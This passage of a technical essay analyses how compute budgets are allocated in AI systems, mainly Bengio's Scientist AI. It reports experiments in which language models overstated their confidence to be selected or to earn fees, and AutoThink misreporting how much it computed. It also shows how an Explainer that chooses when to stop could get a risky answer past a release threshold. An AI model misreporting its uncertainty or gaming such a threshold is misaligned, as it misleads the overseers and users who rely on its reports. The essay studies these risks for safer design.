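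Both corrections depend on knowing the benefit accurately. When Zhou and colleagues misstated it by 5 per cent, the selection matched the agents' real beliefs only about 15 per cent of the time with Boutilier's correction and 46.5 per cent with the added charge. The smooth sampling rule is much less sensitive to error. A price gap of 5 per cent changes the report from 0.25 to 0.238 and the budget from 15.8 samples to 15.4.

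A developer could also train a separate estimator to predict the first network's error, and leave the penalty for computing out of the estimator's training. If the estimator reads the first network's internal state, the developer must freeze that network or block the gradient between them. Otherwise, the first network could learn internal states that shift the estimator's predictions toward budgets that lower the first network's own loss.

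### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Misreporting also has a simpler cause, which is that the usual training gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. A reward for correct answers alone treats a lucky guess like a justified answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a score for the model's stated confidence, *q*:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \big(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2$$

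A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90 per cent confidence and −0.25 if given with 50 per cent. The first term is necessary because a model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. With both terms, an honest model whose answer is right with probability *p* scores *p*² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

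Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack information. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence:

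| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correct answers was right 63 per cent of the time with a calibration error of 0.37, which implies that its reported confidence was almost always near 100 per cent. That confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An allocator relying on that confidence would give nearly every question the same budget. The ordinary reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA, apparently because accuracy rose towards the model's already very high confidence, but it made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions.

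On math problems, the calibration reward lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10, and the separate classifier also reached 0.10. The classifier was better at ranking, which may matter more for an allocator deciding which questions need more work. Given one right and one wrong answer, it gave higher confidence to the right one 78 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the model trained with the calibration reward. But the classifier is a second model as large as the first, so running it adds considerable computation.

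Reporting confidence accurately also takes computation. On HotpotQA, the model with the calibration reward used 249 tokens per question when it reasoned about its uncertainty and 113 when it did not. Skipping that reasoning raised its calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09. If an allocator needs an accurate report before it sets a budget, producing the report may therefore take more tokens than an easy question needs in total.

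### Miscalibration and strategic distortion

In these experiments, the stated confidence never determined a budget, so the errors are miscalibration. Strategic distortion is an additional gap between what a model reports when nothing depends on the report and what it reports when something does. A test for it must hold the question and evidence fixed and change only the consequences of the report.

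Zhou and colleagues ran such a test on 200 web-search tasks. Three language models acted as six agents, of which the two most confident would be selected. Each agent stated its confidence in a piece of evidence, then restated it under different payoffs described in the prompt. When selection brought a benefit, average confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral repeat of the question, and 95.8 per cent of the agents that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so. Adding a proper scoring rule reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still crossed, as we would expect from the inequality for cutoffs.

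In another test, the agents could use a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. With the scoring rule alone, 75.3 per cent crossed the cutoff. Cancelling the benefit of selection reduced this to 2.1 per cent, and adding the charge for displacing others reduced it to 0.8 per cent. Better calculation thus seems to amplify an incentive's effects, whether the incentive is well or badly designed.

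In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) separated the two effects even more cleanly by telling a language model its true chance of success. The model played an agent that earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it, and it could report either high or low confidence. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, but hardly ever reported low confidence on tasks it had been told it would probably complete. When its own estimates of the payoffs for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher payoff 95 per cent of the time, which suggests calculation more than a general habit of sounding confident.

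They then used real math questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances of answering correctly. It overstated its accuracy by an average of 0.096 when asked directly and 0.192 in the game, so about half of the overstatement in the game came from miscalibration and half from the incentive. Its confidence also became less informative, with the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers falling from 0.285 to 0.139.

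In the sampling example, the network always divided its variance by four, so anyone who knew both prices could recover the true figure from the report. But when a model gives the same high report for easy and hard tasks, an allocator cannot use the report to tell them apart. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's misreporting eliminated 68 per cent of what the user could have gained from delegation, and that most of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model misreported.

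Strategic distortion has therefore appeared in language models, but in both experiments a prompt described the incentive, which was selection or a fee. Neither experiment trained a network whose reported uncertainty set its own budget. The closest trained example in the earlier sections is AutoThink, which learned to write the marker for a direct answer and then reason at length. The model was misreporting how much computation it used, not how uncertain it was.

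A network trained at one fixed pair of prices might also distort its reports without calculating anything. It could learn to divide every variance by four and keep doing so after deployment, even if the allocator ignored its reports. A test that changed only the prompt would class this as miscalibration. To find the cause, a developer would have to retrain the network with equal prices and see whether the factor of four disappeared.

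### Computational uncertainty in Scientist AI

To decide how many samples to draw, Scientist AI would need a measure of how much of its uncertainty comes from limited computation. The Predictor's ordinary probabilities do not provide one. A probability of 0.5 is the most uncertain forecast possible for a yes-or-no outcome, but for a fair coin toss it is the exact answer, and further computation would not improve it.

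Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about the posterior itself, for example whether the posterior probability of heads is between 0.49 and 0.51. As with the Montreal query, any doubt about this comes from too little computation. They measure the doubt by the entropy of the answer, the function *H* used earlier for the log score. An answer of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06, and 0.6 has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. The Scaffold could then request more explanations where the entropy is high.

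Training does not directly push the Predictor to distort such answers, because the training objective is lowest at the exact posterior and includes no penalty for computation. The conflict would appear if developers trained the Predictor and an allocator together, with a penalty for each sample. They would then need one of the remedies for the report, such as a stop-gradient between the budget and the Predictor.

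Honest answers about the posterior can still be wrong, since they come from the same limited network. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident errors become vanishingly rare as training computation grows, provided the Predictor converges to the posterior. At one setting of their definition, a confident error is an answer below 5 per cent when the posterior is above 10 per cent. The proof does not establish how common these errors are after a given amount of training, and they leave quantifying computational uncertainty to future work.

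The paper suggests building an explicit estimator of the error in the Predictor's estimates of deployment risk, so that the Scaffold can apply a stricter threshold when the error may be large. A developer might want to use the same estimator to set the inference budget. If training then penalized the estimator for compute use, it would learn to understate the error. The Scaffold would then stop sampling too early and leave too small a safety margin.

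## Fixed budgets and learned budgets in non-agentic designs

A designer can avoid this conflict by not letting a trained estimator control the budget. Every query could get the same budget, the user could choose it, or the Scaffold could calculate it with a written formula. The alternative is to train an allocator. These arrangements differ in who makes the choice and in what training could still distort:

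| Arrangement | Who chooses | Information used | What people can inspect | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same budget for every query | The designer, in advance | Average results on past queries | One number | None over the total |
| Budget set per request | The user or application developer | The task, the deadline and the bill | The setting and the tokens used | To win larger budgets from users, if training rewards later results |
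| Formula in Scaffold code | The designer, through the formula | Results so far on the query | The formula and its inputs | To distort the inputs, if training counts the resulting budget |
| Learned allocator | Training | Anything in the query or the network's internal state | The choices, but not easily the reasons | To serve whatever the reward measures |

When every query gets the same budget, a network has no incentive to misreport its uncertainty, because the report no longer affects how long the network computes. The other arrangements use more information about each query, and each can bring back some of that incentive.

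### The price of a single budget

In the earlier example of a network that averages *k* samples, the expected error plus the penalty for computing was *v*/*k* + *ck*, where *v* is the variance of one sample and *c* is the penalty per sample. Suppose *c* is 0.001, half the queries are easy (*v* = 0.01) and half are hard (*v* = 0.25). The best separate budgets are 3 samples for easy queries and 16 for hard ones, with an average total of 0.0190. The best single budget is 11 samples, with an average total of 0.0228. It uses more samples on average than the separate budgets and has a larger average error.

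If we ignore rounding, the ratio between the two totals is

$$\frac{\text{total with one budget}}{\text{total with separate budgets}} = \frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[v]}}{\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{v}]}$$

The ratio is 1.20 here, so a single budget raises the total by 20 per cent. If all queries had the same variance, the ratio would be 1 and a single budget would not raise the total.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) gave early evidence that language models also lose efficiency from uniform budgets. It compared two ways of using extra computation: searching with a model that scores each reasoning step, and adapting the model's distribution of answers to the prompt. The better method depended on the difficulty of the prompt. Choosing the strategy for each prompt was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N, which generates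 a set number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score. That gain came from choosing both the method and the amount of computation better, so it overstates the loss from fixing the amount alone.

A more direct measurement comes from Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*. They took the recorded reasoning of seven models on five multiple-choice tests, cut it off at a fixed length, and made the model answer immediately. A limit of 1,500 tokens reduced the estimated cost to 38 per cent of a full run and average accuracy from 76.9 to 71.7 per cent. The loss was very uneven:

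| Test | Full reasoning | Cut at 1,500 tokens | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 88.3% | 72.9% | 15.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 66.3% | 59.7% | 6.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.1% | 84.3% | 1.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 48.9% | 47.5% | 1.4 |
| MedQA | 95.1% | 94.1% | 1.0 |

The models were least accurate on MedXpertQA, but reasoning beyond 1,500 tokens improved their accuracy little on that test. An allocator that gave tests more time solely because their scores were low would waste much of the extra time.

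Part of the loss came from how the answer was produced after the cut. When a separate decision model called Jev read the last 1,000 or so tokens of reasoning and picked the answer, the loss was only 1.1 points, and the saving was 65.5 per cent of the cost of a full run. Wang and colleagues also selected a policy for each combination of model and test, aiming for the lowest cost with at most 1 point of accuracy lost. On questions not used for the selection, these policies saved 71.3 per cent of the cost and lost 0.58 points. The savings are estimates from replaying saved answers, but they suggest that one fixed limit can provide most of the benefit without deciding at run time when to stop.

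Giving every query the largest budget doesn't always solve the problem either. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) studied a task in which a model picks out a described object in a video with sound. Each of the three budgets (zero, short and long) was preferred in fewer than 60 per cent of cases. Assigning each case its preferred budget scored 5.3 to 7.4 points higher than always reasoning at length. A learned allocator would probably achieve only part of that gain, because it would have to predict which budget each case needs.

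*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning under a fixed computation budget improves accuracy within that budget but reduces the gains from allowing more computation at run time.

### Budgets that users set

Some language models let application developers set the budget for each request. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes a setting for the number of reasoning tokens, with a minimum of 1,024. It recommends starting near the minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones. This number is a target, and a separate setting places a hard limit on total output. Each response includes the number of tokens used for reasoning.

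Stating a token budget in the prompt gives much weaker control. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when prompted to use 256, and 735 when prompted to use 1,024. Its accuracy on school math problems was the same at every requested length. L1 stayed far closer to requested lengths, but only because its training penalized it for missing them. When *Mid-Think* (2026) enforced budgets instead of requesting them, both length and accuracy rose with the budget.

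An enforced limit matters only if the model comes close to it. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at a medium setting used an average of 7 to 20 per cent of their allowed reasoning tokens. Raising that limit would have changed very little, and halving it might not have changed much either. An auditor therefore needs to know how many tokens the model used as well as the limit.

Newer models give users less control over the amount of reasoning. Anthropic has deprecated token budgets for its Claude 4.6 models, and models from version 4.7 onwards, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, reject them. Users instead choose an effort level from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes this setting as soft guidance and says the model "decides for itself whether to think and how much". AWS's *Adaptive thinking* says users of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cannot switch reasoning off. OpenAI's reasoning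 models also take effort levels rather than token counts, according to Docker's documentation. In the Claude models, a learned allocator now sets the amount of reasoning, though a hard limit on total output remains.

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort setting in its programming agent affects, as well as reasoning, how many files the model reads, how much it checks its work, and how far it continues before consulting the user. A user who wants more careful reasoning therefore also gets an agent that does more on its own. A non-agentic design would need separate settings for reasoning and action, so that a larger inference budget does not widen the range of actions.

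Users of Scientist AI could safely choose how much computation goes into an ordinary forecast, up to a limit. Letting them set the budget for the Scaffold's harm check would be unsafe, because someone asking about a toxin could choose the smallest budget in the hope that a rough harm estimate would let the answer through.

### Who sets the Explainer's budget

The designers could write the budget into the Scaffold as a formula. Requirement 5.19 of the Scientist AI paper, which requires explicit, audited criteria for selections outside the Predictor, would then apply. Bengio and colleagues give examples of acceptable criteria, including the training objective, calibration on the fixed dataset, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. None concerns computing time, but a stopping formula could meet the same standard.

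The sampling program already uses such a formula. An auditor can read its one-line stopping rule and check all 39 combinations of results that can arise. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) takes a similar approach for language models. Its controller changes only the number of samples, up to eight. Among other comparisons, the paper tests it against a system that always draws eight samples and picks the final answer in the same way, so any difference comes from the budget.

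It is unclear whether Requirement 5.19 applies to the Explainer's samples, because Bengio and colleagues do not say how many sets of statements the Explainer proposes or which part of the system decides the number. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues and the abstracts on LawZero's research page do not include this information either.

The paper's notation makes the gap harder to close. *Q* usually stands for the full prediction, including any average over the Explainer's statements. On that reading, sampling happens inside the Predictor, where Requirement 5.19 does not apply. However, two samples can produce a different forecast from twenty, and the requirement covers any choice between candidate outputs. Designers who want it to cover this choice should therefore treat the number of samples as the Scaffold's decision.

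The safety bound also requires the system to use the same number of samples, or the same formula for setting that number, in training and deployment. The bound groups Predictors by their training loss, which depends on how the system calculates its answers. If the developers measured the loss with seven samples per query and the deployed system drew two, the loss would describe a different set of forecasts from the ones the system makes.

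Letting the Explainer, the part that generates explanations, decide when to stop would be particularly risky. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to an untrusted prover whose arguments are checked by a limited but trustworthy verifier. A prover that chooses when to stop has a large advantage, because it can keep arguing until the verifier happens to agree.

For example, suppose the Scaffold releases an answer if its estimated risk is below 5 per cent. The correct estimate is 6 per cent, and single-sample estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the system always averages 20 samples, the average falls below 5 per cent about 1.3 per cent of the time. If the Explainer can stop as soon as the running average is below 5 per cent, with a maximum of 20 samples, it gets the answer released about 47 per cent of the time. Neither case involves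 a falsified sample. A stopping formula should therefore never depend on which side of the release threshold the current estimate is on.

### A learned estimate under a fixed cap

A written formula may be too crude for queries with very different needs. A learned allocator can use more information. In *TTE-Flash* (2026), a small network takes a summary of the input and sets the number of thinking tokens. The designer fixes the maximum, but the reason for any particular choice is hidden in the network's weights.

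A designer could instead train a network only to estimate how much the next sample would improve the answer. The Scaffold would then compare this estimate with a price written in the code. Let *k* be the number of samples drawn so far and *ĝ* the estimated improvement from the next one. The Scaffold could draw another sample if

$$k < 3 \quad\text{or}\quad \big(k < 20 \;\text{ and }\; \hat{g} > 0.002\big)$$

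The network would learn by comparing its estimates with the improvements measured on past queries. If its training did not penalize computation, it would not be rewarded for distorting the estimates to obtain a different budget. The designer could change how heavily computation counts against improvement without retraining the network. Auditors could check the estimates by giving extra samples to some random queries, whereas an allocator that outputs only a budget gives them no estimates to check.

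The limits of 3 and 20 samples bound the harm from a bad estimator. For the sampling program with a uniform prior, the lowest possible average total of error and sampling penalties was 0.032. If the estimates were always too low, the program would stop at 3 samples, for an average total of 0.039. If they were always too high, it would use all 20, for an average total of 0.048, the highest that any pattern of wrong estimates could produce.

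Some queries may need hundreds of samples, and the cap will stop sampling before their answers are reliable. Bengio and colleagues recommend abstaining in safety-critical cases when uncertainty is large. A Scaffold that reached its cap with a very uncertain estimate could therefore return "no prediction" and let a person decide whether to give the query a larger budget.

### Choice within a fixed total

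One objection is that the network can still allocate computation within a fixed total. Thinker, for example, always imagines 19 moves, but it learned which moves to imagine and when to start again. The Explainer would have the same kind of freedom with a fixed number of samples.

This freedom can be much larger than the freedom the cap removes. If the Explainer picks seven statements from 300, there are about 40 trillion possible selections, or 45 bits of choice. Choosing a number of samples from 1 to 20 involves at most 4.3 bits. In the bank example, the choice of explanations alone moved the forecast from 0.2 to 0.9, and a fixed budget would have allowed either forecast.

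A cap still limits resources, even though it leaves this choice open. All 40 trillion selections use the same amount of computation, and none gives the system more processors. The network cannot gain by saving samples because it has no other use for them. A cap that covers every way of computing, including tool calls and other machines, would stop Minsky's machine from converting the planet into hardware, but it would not stop a biased selection of explanations from alarming depositors. Preventing that depends on training that does not reward the network for the effects of its forecasts.

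The reply also assumes that the cap applies to each query separately. If all queries shared a million samples a day, samples saved on one query could improve the answer to another. An allocator trained to divide them well would have an objective that covers the whole day, which would restore part of the longer horizon that per-query training removes.

### Whether competition favours learned allocation

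Even if a fixed or capped budget is safer, developers may not use it if learned allocation is more accurate or needs less computation, as Gwern predicts in an essay on tool AIs. Bengio and colleagues consider the related objection that agents would outcompete any non-agentic system. They reply that the Scaffold can search, query databases and use other tools under explicit criteria. This reply addresses the system's capabilities but not how much computation they require.

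Anthropic's move from token budgets to learned allocation supports the objection. Anthropic recommends learned allocation for workloads that mix trivial and complex requests, where the ratio between the two totals predicts the largest savings. But its documentation does not report a controlled comparison of the two systems. Anthropic also describes token budgets as useful where developers need predictable delays or precise control of costs, as they may for a guardrail that must check every action of another AI system.

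The experimental evidence is mixed. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the single 1,500-token limit with Jev achieved most of the saving that policies selected for each model and test did, but lost about half a point more accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, tested CARE, a training method that teaches a model to reason where it helps. CARE usually matched or beat a standard reinforcement learning method when the token limit was tight. Its advantage tended to shrink as the limit rose, though on one competition, HMMT 2026, it persisted at every limit. Learned allocation therefore seems to improve most on a simple rule when computation is scarce.

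Competition has also not removed the caps. Claude's learned allocation is still subject to a hard limit on total output, so feeding a learned estimate into a capped rule would be a fairly small change from current commercial practice. The main difference is that the designer's code, rather than the trained model, would make the final decision on whether to continue.

Nobody has measured what a system like Scientist AI would lose by using a single budget. Its designers could estimate the loss before choosing a design by measuring how much the Explainer's samples vary on a few thousand past queries and calculating the ratio between the two totals. At a ratio of 1.01, a single budget would be an easy choice. At a ratio of 3, they would probably need the learned estimate, and auditing it would be easier to justify.
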